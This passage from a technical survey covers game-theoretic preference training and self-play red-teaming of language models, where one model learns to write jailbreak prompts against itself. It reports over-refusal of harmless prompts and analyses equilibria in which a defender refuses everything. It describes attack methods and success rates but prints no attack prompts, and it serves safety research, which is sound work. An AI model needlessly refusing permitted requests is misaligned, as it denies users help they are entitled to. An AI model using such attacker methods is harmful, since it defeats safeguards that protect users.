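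Preference training usually gives each answer a single score, but no set of scores can represent preferences that run in a circle. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) shows that such circles can easily arise even when each judge has consistent scores. Its example mixes two such judges 60 to 40. The mixture prefers A to B and B to C with probability 0.514 each, yet prefers C to A with probability 0.536. Any policy that always gives the same answer therefore loses to another policy, so the equilibrium policy has to randomise.

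### Monotone without a penalty, strongly monotone with one

Because the players use copies of one policy, a single operator describes the game. For one prompt, let F(π) list minus each answer's win rate against π. Then

⟨F(π) − F(π'), π − π'⟩ = −P(π ≻ π) + P(π ≻ π') + P(π' ≻ π) − P(π' ≻ π') = −½ + 1 − ½ = 0.

The two middle terms sum to one because one of the two answers always wins. Like the single-turn red-teaming game in policy space, the preference game is monotone but nowhere strongly monotone.

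Developers normally add a penalty β KL(π‖π_ref), where π_ref is the model at the start of training. This adds β log(π/π_ref) and a constant to F, and the inner product becomes

β[KL(π‖π') + KL(π'‖π)] ≥ β‖π − π'‖²,

where the inequality follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard lower bound on KL divergence. The penalised game is strongly monotone with constant β. Its only equilibrium π_β satisfies

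π_β(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π_β)/β).

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the odds between two answers can differ from their odds under the reference policy by a factor of at most e^(1/β).

### The bias from a fixed anchor

A three-answer game from Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues shows how far a fixed anchor can move the solution. In this game, b beats a 90% of the time, c beats b 90% of the time and a beats c 80% of the time. The equilibrium policy chooses a and c 36% of the time each and b 27% of the time. If the reference policy chooses a 80% of the time and the others 10% each, and β = 0.1, the equilibrium policy of the penalised game chooses a 43% of the time, b 38.5% and c 18.5%. A rival that always answers b beats this policy in 60% of comparisons, so the policy no longer has the guarantee that motivated the game.

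DeepNash removes this bias by moving the anchor instead of reducing β. In the example, keeping β at 0.1 and moving the anchor three times lowers the best rival's win rate from 78% to 60%, then 55%, then 51%.

### Solving a sequence of regularised games

Wang, Ma and colleagues (*Magnetic Preference Optimization*, 2025) and Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues both apply DeepNash's outer loop to language models. The penalty with the moving anchor has weight τ. The KL argument from Stratego applies directly if a whole answer counts as one action.

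Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) solves each penalised game with magnetic mirror descent, the one-loop method from the Stratego work. Wang and colleagues prove that the exact solutions of the successive games converge to an equilibrium of the original game. They also state a convergence theorem for anchors that move after a fixed number of inner steps.

COMAL uses the same outer loop and can use almost any standard preference-training method as its inner solver. Its first theorem is that the last iterate converges for any fixed τ if each inner problem is solved exactly and there is an equilibrium that gives positive probability to every answer the initial model can produce.

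A second theorem allows approximate solutions if the KL divergence between the exact and actual solutions in round t is at most a constant divided by t⁴. Distance scales like the square root of KL divergence, so the distance errors fall like 1/t² and have a finite sum, as in Rockafellar's theorem. The inner solver needs only about log t steps to meet this bound. But the constant depends exponentially on the smallest equilibrium probability. In the three-answer example it is about 10⁻³¹, which makes the bound far too strict for any training run to meet.

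Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues present this tolerance for error as an advance over MPO, because they say MPO's theorems require exact solutions. But the published version of MPO refers to an additional theorem for approximate solutions.

MPO's implementation departs from its theory in a more important way. To save memory, it keeps one extra model that serves as both the anchor and the opponent, and replaces it periodically. Between replacements the policy trains against a frozen opponent. If that training reached its optimum, the result would be

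π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π_old)/τ).

This is a multiplicative-weights step, which uses the opponent's old policy. A proximal step would have P(y ≻ π_new) on the right-hand side. Whether the method converges depends on this difference. In the three-answer game, with the same start and τ = 0.1, the first multiplicative-weights step lowers the best rival's win rate from 78% to 68%, and the second raises it to 89%. Stopping each inner loop early reduces the effect, but the convergence theorem covers neither version.

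### Results with moving anchors

Wang and colleagues tested MPO on safety, so their experiment is the closest of these to red-teaming. They trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, for three rounds on prompts from two safety datasets, using a preference model of the same size as the judge. A separate cost model scored the answers, giving safer ones lower scores. GPT-4o also compared each trained model with the starting model.

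| Model | Cost on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts | Cost on HH-Harmless prompts | Wins against starting model | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.37 | 11.33 | – | – |
| MPO, round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 | 51.8% | 21.7% |
| MPO, round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 | 69.9% | 10.8% |
| MPO, round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 | 79.5% | 9.6% |
| Same number of prompts, no self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 | 30.1% | 15.7% |

Self-play clearly helped here, and a version with a fixed anchor did worse than the full method. Neither result shows convergence. Costs were still falling in the third round, and the prompts came from fixed datasets, so no attacker looked for new weaknesses.

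In the COMAL experiments on a three-answer game, three iterative methods cycled away from the equilibrium. INPO, which keeps a fixed anchor, converged to the wrong policy, while COMAL reached the equilibrium. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues also trained two language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, for 18 iterations. They moved COMAL's anchor after every six iterations, so it moved only twice before the final round.

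On Llama, COMAL's final model beat the best INPO checkpoint in 64% of comparisons and the best checkpoint of Iter-IPO, which moves its reference at every iteration, in 60%. Both INPO and Iter-IPO deteriorated sharply after the sixth iteration. The comparison is confounded because COMAL switched from a weak penalty to a strong one after its first round, whereas each of the other runs used one strength throughout. On Qwen, all methods kept the same weak penalty, and COMAL still won 58% of comparisons against INPO and 57% against Iter-IPO. This supports the moving anchor more directly, though the judge was the same one used to train all the methods.

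On Llama, COMAL beat the starting model 90% of the time, compared with 94% for Iter-IPO. This is not evidence against convergence, because an equilibrium policy need not be the best reply to any particular opponent. The moving anchor also did not cause a broad loss of skills. Llama's scores changed from 77.0 to 77.5 in school mathematics, from 79.2 to 77.2 in coding and from 66.4 to 63.3 on a set of hard reasoning tasks.

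COMAL's theorem for its inner solver does not explain these results. The theorem requires a step size of at most τ/(τ² + ½). In its notation, the main setting has τ of about 0.0007 and a step size of 500, far above the limit of 0.0013. Each inner game also received only six large updates.

### Gradient steps in the weights

The proofs for MPO and COMAL assume that the players can set probabilities directly. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) instead analyses gradient steps on the model's weights. It keeps the fixed penalty β KL(π‖π_ref) to hold the model near its starting point, so its target is π_β rather than π⋆.

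Their basic algorithm, self-play policy gradient, repeats four steps:

1. Draw a prompt x and two answers, y and y', from the current policy.
2. Ask the judge which is better, and set p = 1 if it prefers y and p = 0 otherwise.
3. Compute A = ½ − p + β[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − log(π(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x))], and cut it off at −M and M.
4. Average (∇log π(y|x) − ∇log π(y'|x)) · A over a batch, and move the weights a step of size γ in the opposite direction.

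At the start of training the bracket is zero, so A is −½ when y wins, and the update makes y more likely. As y becomes more likely than under the reference policy, the bracket grows and weakens the update. Apart from the cutoff and a constant factor, this is the gradient of Online IPO, an existing method that fits the log-odds of two answers to the judge's preference.

The update treats the opponent as fixed, although the opponent is the same network and so changes with the policy. Let J(θ; μ), the loss of the policy with weights θ against a fixed opponent μ, be μ's win rate plus the KL penalty. Let S, the suboptimality in the penalised game, be how much the policy could reduce this loss against a frozen copy of itself. The convergence proof makes five assumptions.

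| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A1, Lipschitz policy | Moving the weights by a distance r changes the policy by at most Gr |
| A2, smooth loss | The gradient of J changes by at most L times the distance moved |
| A3, Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality | ‖∇J‖² + ε_PL ≥ 2mS, with the opponent set to the current policy |
| A4, safe correction | Any adjustment after a step, such as clipping the weights, never raises S |
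| A5, controlled noise | The gradient estimate has bias of at most ε_grad, and its variance shrinks in proportion to the batch size |

A3 replaces convexity with the requirement that a policy far from equilibrium has a large gradient, so training cannot stall at a bad point. The polynomial game in network weights violated this condition because both gradients were zero at the origin, where exploitability was 50. The allowance ε_PL covers policies that the network cannot represent exactly.

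Tiapkin and colleagues verify the assumptions for tabular softmax policies with a single prompt and for policies whose Fisher information matrix has no eigenvalues near zero. This matrix measures how strongly each direction in weight space changes the policy. Language models do not meet the eigenvalue condition as written, because each weight change that leaves every output the same gives the matrix a zero eigenvalue. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality allows such flat directions, so A3 could still hold for a language model, but this proof does not establish it.

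### The opponent moves too

The theorem also requires a stability condition, βm ≥ G². A short calculation explains its form. Suppose the policy takes a small step along the exact gradient g. Against a frozen opponent, the loss falls by about γ‖g‖². But the opponent moves as well, which can raise the suboptimality by at most

γG‖g‖ · √(S/(2β)).

This bound holds because A1 limits how far the policy moves and the KL penalty keeps the best response within a distance proportional to √(S/β). Under A3, ‖g‖ is at least √(2mS) when ε_PL is zero. The ratio of possible harm to gain is then at most G/(2√(βm)). Under the stability condition this ratio is at most one half, so every small step makes progress.

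With exact gradients and γ = 1/(2L), the suboptimality then shrinks by a factor of 1 − m/(4L) per step, down to a floor set by ε_PL. With sampled gradients, the proof uses step sizes that shrink like 1/t and batch sizes that grow like t. Reaching accuracy ε then takes about 1/ε² comparisons in the tabular case and 1/ε⁴ in the general case with many prompts, up to logarithmic factors.

The stability condition requires a very large β. For a tabular policy, the paper's appendix gives G = 1 and a formula for m that depends on the smallest reference probability. With two equally likely answers, β must be at least about 7. At that value, the odds between the answers can change by at most 15%, so the solution is almost the same as the reference policy. With 100 equally likely answers, β must be about 10,000. The paper's experiments use values of 0.01 and below.

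Whether the method needs this much regularisation is uncertain, and the authors leave the question open. A direct calculation for the tabular case suggests that it does not, at least near the solution. Let θ be the scores that softmax turns into probabilities, let P be the table of win probabilities, and let H = diag(π) − ππᵀ. At π_β, the Jacobian of the self-play gradient is

HPᵀH + βH.

The first term is antisymmetric, because Pᵀ is antisymmetric apart from a constant that H removes, so it produces only rotation. The second term is positive in every direction that changes the policy. For any β above zero, the game is therefore strongly monotone in the scores near the equilibrium, and small exact gradient steps converge if they start close enough to it. At β = 0 only the rotation remains, as in the tanh game.

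The same calculation suggests that growing batches may be unnecessary. In a strongly monotone region, shrinking the steps is enough to control the noise, for the reason given with the comply-or-refuse game. Tiapkin and colleagues argue instead that the need for growing batches is intrinsic, because noise moves the opponent as well as the policy.

Their experimental evidence for the stability condition is also indirect. In rock-paper-scissors with β = 0.01, the suboptimality rose and fell during training, which they take as a sign that small β prevents last-iterate convergence. But it fluctuated under every method they tested, including their own stabilised one. A policy can approach equilibrium while its suboptimality fluctuates, so these curves rule out steady improvement but not convergence.

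### A second anchor

The proximal outer loop removes the explicit condition on β by adding a second penalty. From the current policy πₖ, the next one solves the game in which each player pays

β KL(π‖π_ref) + τ KL(π‖πₖ).

The anchor π_ref stays fixed while πₖ moves. The two penalties combine into one of weight β + τ, anchored at a weighted geometric mean of π_ref and πₖ. Each inner game therefore has the same form as the original, and self-play policy gradient can solve it. Unlike the original game, it can satisfy the stability condition even if β is small, because τ can be large.

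An exact outer step satisfies

(β + τ) KL(π_β‖πₖ₊₁) ≤ τ KL(π_β‖πₖ),

so it divides the divergence from the solution by at least 1 + β/τ. If τ is ten times β, each step removes about 9% of the divergence. COMAL's moving anchor leads away from the reference policy towards the original equilibrium. Here the fixed penalty remains in place, and the second anchor affects only the route.

For inexact steps, the error measure is ε, the squared spread across answers of the gradient left over in policy space. At an exact solution every answer has the same gradient, so the spread is zero. If ε stays below a constant, the divergence after k steps is at most

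(1 + β/(2τ))⁻ᵏ · KL(π_β‖π₀) + 2ε/β².

Under strong monotonicity, the errors need not have a finite sum, but a constant error ε leaves a floor under the divergence. With β = 0.01 the floor is 20,000ε, so ε must be below 5 × 10⁻⁷ to bring the divergence below 0.01. Applying this to training also requires that a small gradient in the weights imply a small gradient in policy space, which Tiapkin and colleagues verify for the same two kinds of policy.

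The main theorem combines the two loops and shows that, for any β up to 1, the last iterate reaches accuracy ε with high probability, apart from the network's approximation error. The number of comparisons grows with 1/ε at the same rate as before. That rate leaves out constants, and in the tabular case the bound on m that holds over the whole run contains a factor of about e^(−6/β) when τ is much larger than β. At β = 0.01, this factor is e^(−600). A τ large enough to offset it would make each outer step almost useless. The theorem therefore proves that the method converges, but it doesn't explain why τ = 10β works in practice.

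### Nash Prox

Nash Prox is the practical version. It merges the two loops and uses a moving average of the weights as the second anchor. For each pair of answers, it combines the two penalties in one quantity,

ℓ(y) = [β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + τ log(π(y|x)/π_target(y|x))]/(β + τ),

and minimises the squared difference between ℓ(y) − ℓ(y') and (p − ½)/(β + τ). After each gradient step, the weights of the anchor π_target move a fraction κ of the way towards the current weights:

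θ_target ← (1 − κ)θ_target + κθ.

About 1/κ gradient steps then serve as one proximal step. If training converges, the anchor and the policy become equal, so the second penalty vanishes and the policy solves the original penalised game.

For a tabular softmax policy, the moving average averages scores, which produces a normalised geometric mean of the earlier policies. A KL penalty towards that mean equals, up to a constant, a weighted sum of the KL penalties towards each of those policies. This holds only approximately in a deep network. The convergence theorem covers anchors that move after each inner game, but not this moving average.

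Tiapkin and colleagues also let κ shrink as 1/(ct + 1), where t counts gradient steps. With c = 0.3, the average age of the weights in the anchor is about 23% of the training so far, so the lag keeps growing. In their tests, the shrinking κ performed as well as the best constant one and was easier to tune, although long lags could make training collapse in Savcı's experiments with other games.

The main synthetic test used random games with 100 answers, a small neural network and β = 0.01. The network received a description of each game and chose a policy. Over 25 random seeds, Nash Prox reached lower suboptimality than Online IPO and three other methods. Updating the anchor gradually also worked better than updating it all at once every 10, 100 or 1,000 steps.

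Extragradient preference optimisation (EGPO), which Zhou, Fazel and Du introduced in 2025, replaces the inner game with extragradient's two-step update. According to Tiapkin and colleagues, its policy-gradient form needs answers drawn uniformly from all possible answers, which is impractical for text. In rock-paper-scissors, EGPO did well early in training, but Nash Prox did better later. With the neural network, EGPO's extra step was not enough to stabilise training.

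The team trained Gemma-3-4B on about 80,000 prompts, with a 2-billion-parameter model as judge. A larger model, Gemma-3-27B, then compared answers to held-out prompts. Nash Prox won 94.3% of comparisons against the starting model, 56.3% against Online IPO and 53.4% against Online DPO, a method based on single scores. The last two figures have margins of error of 1.7 percentage points at 99.9% confidence. All three figures leave out the roughly 40% of comparisons in which the larger judge changed its choice when the order of the answers was reversed. The team excluded EGPO because they estimated that the existing code would need about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

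The comparison with Online IPO is informative because the two methods had nearly the same total damping but applied it differently. After tuning, Online IPO used a fixed penalty of weight 0.01. Nash Prox used a total weight of 0.011, of which 0.001 pulled towards the starting model and the rest towards a target that moved with the policy. Online IPO could also have used a fixed weight of 0.001, but it did better with 0.01.

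Still, this is evidence of a better model and doesn't show convergence, because the batch size stayed at 32 prompts instead of growing and nobody trained a new opponent to look for weaknesses in the final policy. The synthetic results also transferred imperfectly to language models, where Online DPO beat Online IPO despite having diverged in the synthetic games.

### Which premises survive in red-teaming

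Symmetry is the easiest premise to replace. Any two-player zero-sum game becomes symmetric if a coin toss decides who plays which role. A strategy is then a pair z = (ρ, π), a way to attack and a way to defend. If the judge's scores lie between −1 and 1, define

P(z ≻ z') = ½ + ¼[V(ρ', π) − V(ρ, π')].

This lies between 0 and 1, is linear in each strategy, and its values before and after the strategies swap places add up to one. The red-teaming game in policy space is therefore a preference game between complete strategies, and an exact proximal loop can converge in it. The loop can converge without the coin toss, because the KL proof from Stratego covers two separate players.

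The analysis of gradient training depends more on the shared action set. Self-play policy gradient samples two answers to one prompt and compares them. A defender can do the same with an attacker's prompt, but an attacker would have to compare two prompts by the answers they provoke, and that comparison changes whenever the defender does. The harm from the opponent's movement then depends on a second network, with its own G and m, so a theorem for red-teaming would have to bound both networks' movements together. Tiapkin and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Zeng and co-authors that covers separate players with softmax policies and entropy-style penalties, but it uses alternating updates and unequal step sizes.

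A preference game is also zero-sum by construction, because exactly one answer wins each comparison. Red-teaming is zero-sum only if the developer gives the attacker the exact opposite of the defender's reward. Winning a comparison doesn't show that an answer is safe, since one answer wins even when both are unsafe. The safety of a defender that wins half its comparisons against every rival therefore depends on the judge's preferences and the available answers.

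The fixed prompt distribution is the hardest premise to give up, because every guarantee above is an average over ρ. An average suboptimality of 0.01 allows a policy to lose every comparison on 2% of prompts. That may be acceptable for a chatbot whose users send prompts like those in the training data, but an attacker would send only the prompts on which the policy loses.

A changing ρ also undermines the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality. For a tabular defender, the gradient on a prompt is proportional to ρ(x), the rate at which the attacker sends it. The squared gradient therefore falls like ρ(x)², while the prompt's contribution to suboptimality falls only like ρ(x). As ρ(x) goes to zero, so does the constant m for that prompt. An anchor for the attacker prevents this in principle, but only weakly. With τ = 0.1 and scores between −1 and 1, an attacker at the solution of its penalised game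 may send a prompt at only two billionths of the anchor's rate.

In ordinary training, the KL penalty measures the defender's drift from its anchor only on the prompts it receives, so the penalty depends on the attacker's choices. If each player's reward includes only its own penalty, the game is no longer zero-sum and monotonicity can fail. DeepNash added the opponent's penalty to each player's reward, which makes the single-turn game convex-concave again. This also gives the attacker a reason to send prompts on which the defender has changed most, whether or not the answers are harmful.

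That repair is not enough for the convergence proof, which uses the same measure of distance from equilibrium throughout the run. Each prompt's weight in the penalty must therefore stay fixed while the attacker changes. A developer could keep the weights fixed by measuring the defender's drift on prompts from a fixed distribution, such as the initial attacker's, while computing its rewards on the current attacker's prompts. That fixed distribution would have to include every prompt the attacker might later send. With a finite sample, the penalty would control drift on new attacks only as far as the network generalised from the sampled prompts.

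## Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

The guarantees for preference games assume that prompts come from a fixed distribution. Self-RedTeam, which Liu and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, drops that assumption by training an attacker to write the prompts. It uses one language model as both attacker and defender, so each update to the attacker also changes the defender.

### How a round works

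A round starts with a seed, a plain request from the WildJailbreak dataset. Liu and colleagues used 26,000 seeds, half harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, and the defender receives the rest unchanged. The attacker tries to turn a harmful seed into a harmful prompt that the defender fails to refuse, and a harmless seed into a prompt that only looks harmful. Before writing its public text, each role reasons in a passage that neither the opponent nor the judge sees.

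The judge is WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters. It labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. If h is the reward for a harmless answer and q the reward for refusing correctly, the defender earns:

| Prompt | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | h + q | h − q | −h − q |
| Harmless | h − q | h + q | −h + q |

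The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, so the attacker gains from needless refusals as well as from harmful answers, as in the comply-or-refuse game. Two further rewards are not zero-sum. Each role gains or loses a fixed amount depending on whether its reasoning and answer follow the required format. The attacker also gains if its prompt keeps the seed's harmful or harmless label, and loses if the label changes.

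Training uses REINFORCE++, a policy-gradient method, with a weak KL penalty (weight 0.01) towards a fixed anchor, the initial checkpoint. The trainer standardises each role's rewards separately, subtracting that role's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Liu and colleagues found this step critical for a single model to learn from opposing rewards. Both roles learn from games played with the current weights, so the method takes simultaneous gradient steps without solving an inner game.

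The full version also trains the model on 30,000 answers that the initial model wrote to ordinary prompts, which protects its conversational quality. Runs stopped after 200 steps and took two to four hours on four GPUs.

### What changed after training

The table gives percentage results before and after training with the full version. The first three columns are attack success rates on fixed sets of adversarial prompts. The fourth is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered, and the last is a win rate on a test of general helpfulness.

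| Model | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | Harmless prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.5 → 24.5 | 86.6 → 53.9 | 26.5 → 17.8 | 99.2 → 96.6 | 21.1 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.3 → 17.9 | 86.4 → 48.9 | 27.8 → 16.1 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.9 → 8.0 | 74.2 → 37.2 | 13.1 → 6.4 | 99.2 → 96.9 | 36.9 → 38.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7 → 9.4 | 67.5 → 21.4 | 25.9 → 14.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 | 24.7 → 21.4 |
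| Llama-3.1-8B, safety training removed | 47.8 → 13.8 | 99.1 → 24.0 | 65.4 → 22.1 | 99.2 → 80.6 | 19.7 → 16.3 |

Liu and colleagues' abstract reports an improvement of "up to 95%", which matches a result on plain harmful requests, where the Llama model's failure rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. The reductions on adversarial prompts were smaller but still large. The largest absolute drops came on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training seeds, although the test used a different part of the dataset.

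Other teams retested the Qwen models. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, used a different judge and counted borderline answers as harmful. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, compared Self-RedTeam with a variant of their own. Their results for the 7B model are less favourable than the original ones:

| Test of Qwen2.5-7B | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
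|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 86.4 → 48.9 | 94.8 → 96.0 |
| Wen and colleagues | 70.1 → 44.2 | 94.0 → 90.4 |
| La Malfa and colleagues | 89.7 → 72.6 | 91.2 → 88.8 |

All three teams found that the model became safer. Both retests also found that it refused more harmless prompts than before, whereas the original test found that it refused fewer. The same disagreement appears at 14B.

Attacks that adapt to the model remained effective. Liu and colleagues ran PAIR, which refines a single prompt over repeated attempts, and its success rate fell from 30.5% to 18.5% on the 7B model and from 21.8% to 10.8% on the 14B model. A multi-turn attack still succeeded for 80% of the harmful behaviours tested on the 7B model, down from 88%. Self-RedTeam trains only on single exchanges, so its training did not include multi-turn attacks.

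### Training only one role

Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a frozen defender. The attacker kept a high success rate but settled on a narrow set of attacks, like the attacker in the 2022 DeepMind experiment. A classifier assigned 86% of this attacker's prompts to a single tactic, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the self-play attacker's prompts. The frozen-defender attacker preserved the seed's harmful or harmless label only about 60% of the time.

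A defender trained alone on a fixed set of prompts quickly became almost perfect in training, but did worse on new attacks. When both methods included the extra supervised training, the 14B model's failure rate on WildJailbreak was 50.5% with defender-only training and 37.2% with self-play. Self-play also had the lower failure rate on this benchmark for the other four models. But its advantage depends on which attacks the test contains. On DAN, a benchmark of older jailbreak prompts, self-play did slightly worse than defender-only training for all four models that had kept their original safety training.

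The supervised training makes the model somewhat less robust. Without it, the 14B self-play model failed on only 27.2% of WildJailbreak attacks, but its AlpacaEval win rate was 21.0% instead of 38.1%.

During self-play, the defender started badly and improved steadily until its harmlessness rate levelled off near 100%, while the attacker's success declined. Training that was approaching an equilibrium would produce this curve, but so would an attacker that had stopped finding new attacks, because each point pairs the attacker and defender from the same step. Eight checkpoints per method of the Llama model without safety training provide better evidence on stability. When both methods included supervised training, scores varied less between self-play checkpoints than between defender-only ones.

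### Theorem 1 away from equilibrium

The safety guarantee described with the single-turn game is Theorem 1 in the paper by Liu and colleagues. It uses a simpler score than the training rewards: −1 for an unsafe answer, at least 0 for a safe one and exactly 0 for a refusal. If r(x, π) is the expected score of defender π on prompt x, then at a Nash equilibrium (ρ⋆, π⋆), r(x, π⋆) ≥ 0 for every prompt x, even one that the attacker never sends. Otherwise the attacker could push the score below 0 by always sending x, so the equilibrium score would also be below 0, and the defender could do better by refusing everything.

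Training never reaches an exact equilibrium, so a developer needs a version of the guarantee that tolerates some exploitability ε. Here ε is the best score available against the current attacker minus the current defender's score on its worst prompt. The best score is at least 0 because the defender can always refuse, so the current defender π has r(x, π) ≥ −ε for every prompt x.

Now let p be the probability of an unsafe answer to x, and let s be the best score that a safe answer to x can earn. The expected score is at most −p + (1 − p)s, so

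p ≤ (s + ε)/(1 + s).

For a request where refusing is the best response, s = 0, and an exploitability of ε = 0.1 limits the probability of an unsafe response to 10%. If a helpful safe answer can earn s = 0.5, the limit is 40%. At exact equilibrium, where ε = 0, the limits are 0 and one third.

### Safe on average

That last figure illustrates an objection by Wen and colleagues, who point out that the theorem bounds only an expected score, so good answers can compensate for unsafe ones. Liu and colleagues write their proof as if the defender gave one fixed answer to each prompt, which hides the difference between the expected score and the score of a single answer. But a language model samples its answers, so the two can differ.

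An equilibrium can reach the limit of one third. Suppose the attacker sends only a harmful request on which no answer scores above 0, and the defender refuses it. On another prompt, with s = 0.5, the defender gives an unsafe answer a third of the time and the best safe answer otherwise. The defender's expected score on that prompt is also 0, so the attacker has no reason to switch and the pair is an equilibrium. A user who sent the second prompt three times would have about a 70% chance of receiving at least one unsafe answer.

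Wen and colleagues, who train separate attacker and defender models, propose a stricter target called a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives a best response to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. A defender playing a best response samples only the highest-scoring answers, which are all safe because refusing scores at least 0.

The approximate version is also tighter. If the defender is within ε of the best possible score on each prompt separately, then p ≤ ε/(1 + s), which is 6.7% for s = 0.5 and ε = 0.1. But this condition is harder to meet, because low exploitability does not imply it and the defender learns little from policy gradients about prompts that the attacker rarely sends.

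The benchmark results indicate how large ε is in practice. If safe answers to harmful requests score 0, an attacker that sent the WildJailbreak test prompts would give the trained 7B model an expected score of −0.489, so the model's exploitability is at least 0.489. The true figure is higher, because an attacker could send only the prompts that work. Liu and colleagues tested with sampling turned off, so a prompt that succeeded once would succeed every time. Under that setting, exploitability is at least 1, and the bound on p does not exclude any possible value.

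### Rewards outside the zero-sum core

Adding a term to one player's reward doesn't change the equilibria if the term depends only on the other player's choices. The attacker's two extra rewards, one for format and one for preserving the seed's label, depend only on what the attacker writes. Subtracting both from the defender's reward would therefore make these terms zero-sum without changing either player's incentives.

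The defender's format reward does break the zero-sum form, because it depends on the prompts as well as on the defender. Let f be the size of this reward and w(x) the probability that the defender follows the format on prompt x. In policy space, the zero-sum core contributes nothing to the inner product in the definition of monotonicity, and the format reward contributes

−2f · (the sum, over all prompts x, of [ρ(x) − ρ'(x)] · [w(x) − w'(x)]).

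This is negative whenever the attacker has shifted towards prompts on which the defender's formatting has improved, so the game is no longer monotone. The problem disappears once the defender always follows the format, because w(x) is then 1 everywhere. The defender's KL penalty causes the same problem, as it does in the preference games.

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues treat the extra rewards as soft constraints on the permitted policies. Attackers must remain able to write harmless prompts, and defenders must not refuse them. They state that Theorem 1 still holds under these constraints, but its proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the constraints exclude.

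The theorem still holds, with a modified proof. At equilibrium, a defender that refuses harmful prompts and otherwise behaves like π⋆ cannot outscore π⋆, so π⋆ must score at least 0 on average on the attacker's harmful prompts. If π⋆ scored below 0 on some permitted harmful prompt, the attacker could gain by sending that prompt whenever it received a harmful seed and leaving its harmless prompts unchanged. So π⋆ scores at least 0 on every permitted harmful prompt. The guarantee now covers only prompts that the attacker may write from its seeds.

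### Can the defender refuse everything?

Another criticism, from La Malfa and colleagues, is that the theorem's equilibria include useless defenders. If the attacker sends only prompts on which no safe answer scores above 0, always refusing is a best response. The attacker cannot push a defender that always refuses below 0, so the pair is an equilibrium. The same attacker is also in equilibrium with an ideal defender, which refuses malicious prompts and gives the most helpful safe answer to all others. Both defenders earn 0, so the value of the game does not distinguish them. This is a more extreme case of the two-prompt game at the start, where an equilibrium defender could answer the unsent prompt badly.

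The criticism is correct for the score in Theorem 1 but not for the rewards used in training, where refusing a harmless prompt earns 2q less than answering it safely. If the defender always refused, the attacker would get its highest reward from harmless prompts, and the defender could then increase its own reward by answering them. Half of the seeds are also harmless regardless of the attacker's strategy, which provides a second safeguard.

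For a tabular defender, the training rewards give a stronger guarantee than Theorem 1. The judge labels the text of the prompt, which the defender can read, so every prompt has an answer that earns h + q. The value of the zero-sum core is therefore h + q. At equilibrium the defender earns at least that on every prompt, so it must refuse every harmful prompt and answer every harmless one safely. With exploitability ε, the probability of a harmful answer to a harmful prompt is at most ε/(2(h + q)). These results assume that the judge's labels are correct.

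A neural network can still refuse too much. When Liu and colleagues trained the Llama model without hidden reasoning, it answered only 52.8% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, down from 98.4%. Hidden reasoning raised the figure to 85.2%, and adding the supervised training raised it to 93.6%. The rewards were the same in all three cases, so the over-refusal came from how the model learned, not from the game's equilibria.

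### Two gradients, one set of weights

With separate weights a and d, the two players follow −F(a, d). Self-RedTeam sets a = d = θ and adds the two role gradients, so training follows −G(θ), where

G(θ) = F_a(θ, θ) + F_d(θ, θ)

and the subscripts mark the two players' parts of F. For any two points θ and θ',

⟨G(θ) − G(θ'), θ − θ'⟩ = ⟨F(θ, θ) − F(θ', θ'), (θ, θ) − (θ', θ')⟩.

If F is monotone, the right-hand side is never negative, so G is monotone too. The proximal-point method would then converge to a zero of G, if one exists. But a zero of G may be a point where the two role gradients cancel while each player could still gain by moving alone.

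The game V = ab shows how badly this can fail. With a = b = θ, the attacker pushes θ down at rate θ and the defender pushes it up at the same rate, so θ never moves from its starting value. At θ = 1, the attacker sends only harmless requests and the defender complies with everything. Training has formally converged, but exploitability is 2 and a new attacker would succeed every time.

Standardising the rewards by role makes the direction of the update depend on which role's rewards vary more. If σ_A and σ_D are the standard deviations of the attacker's and defender's rewards, the update becomes (1/σ_D − 1/σ_A)θ. The core rewards are exact opposites and have equal spread, so any difference between σ_A and σ_D comes from the format, label and KL terms. If those terms make the attacker's rewards more variable than the defender's, θ moves away from the equilibrium at zero.

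A real model receives different instructions in each role, so it can behave differently as attacker and defender. A second shared weight φ is enough to represent this, with a = θ + φ and b = θ − φ. The sum of the role gradients now moves θ at rate 2φ and φ at rate −2θ. The weights therefore rotate around θ = φ = 0, where both players mix evenly, and the shared model has the same dynamics as the original game, including its cycles. The only stopping point is this equilibrium, and exact proximal steps would converge to it.

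In general, if the weights can change each role's outputs independently, a point where shared training stops is a stationary point for both roles. If some changes to the attacker's outputs force changes in the defender's, the two roles' gradients can cancel and training can stop at a bad point. How independent the roles are in a language model is an empirical question.

### The gradient-collision argument

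La Malfa and colleagues argue that sharing weights weakens the attacker. They define the defender's objective J_D(θ) as the expected score when the same model, with weights θ, writes both texts, and the attacker's objective J_A(θ) as the expected negative score. To first order, a step along the defender's gradient changes J_A by the step size times ⟨∇J_A, ∇J_D⟩. They conclude that when the two gradients are aligned, improving the defender also improves the attacker.

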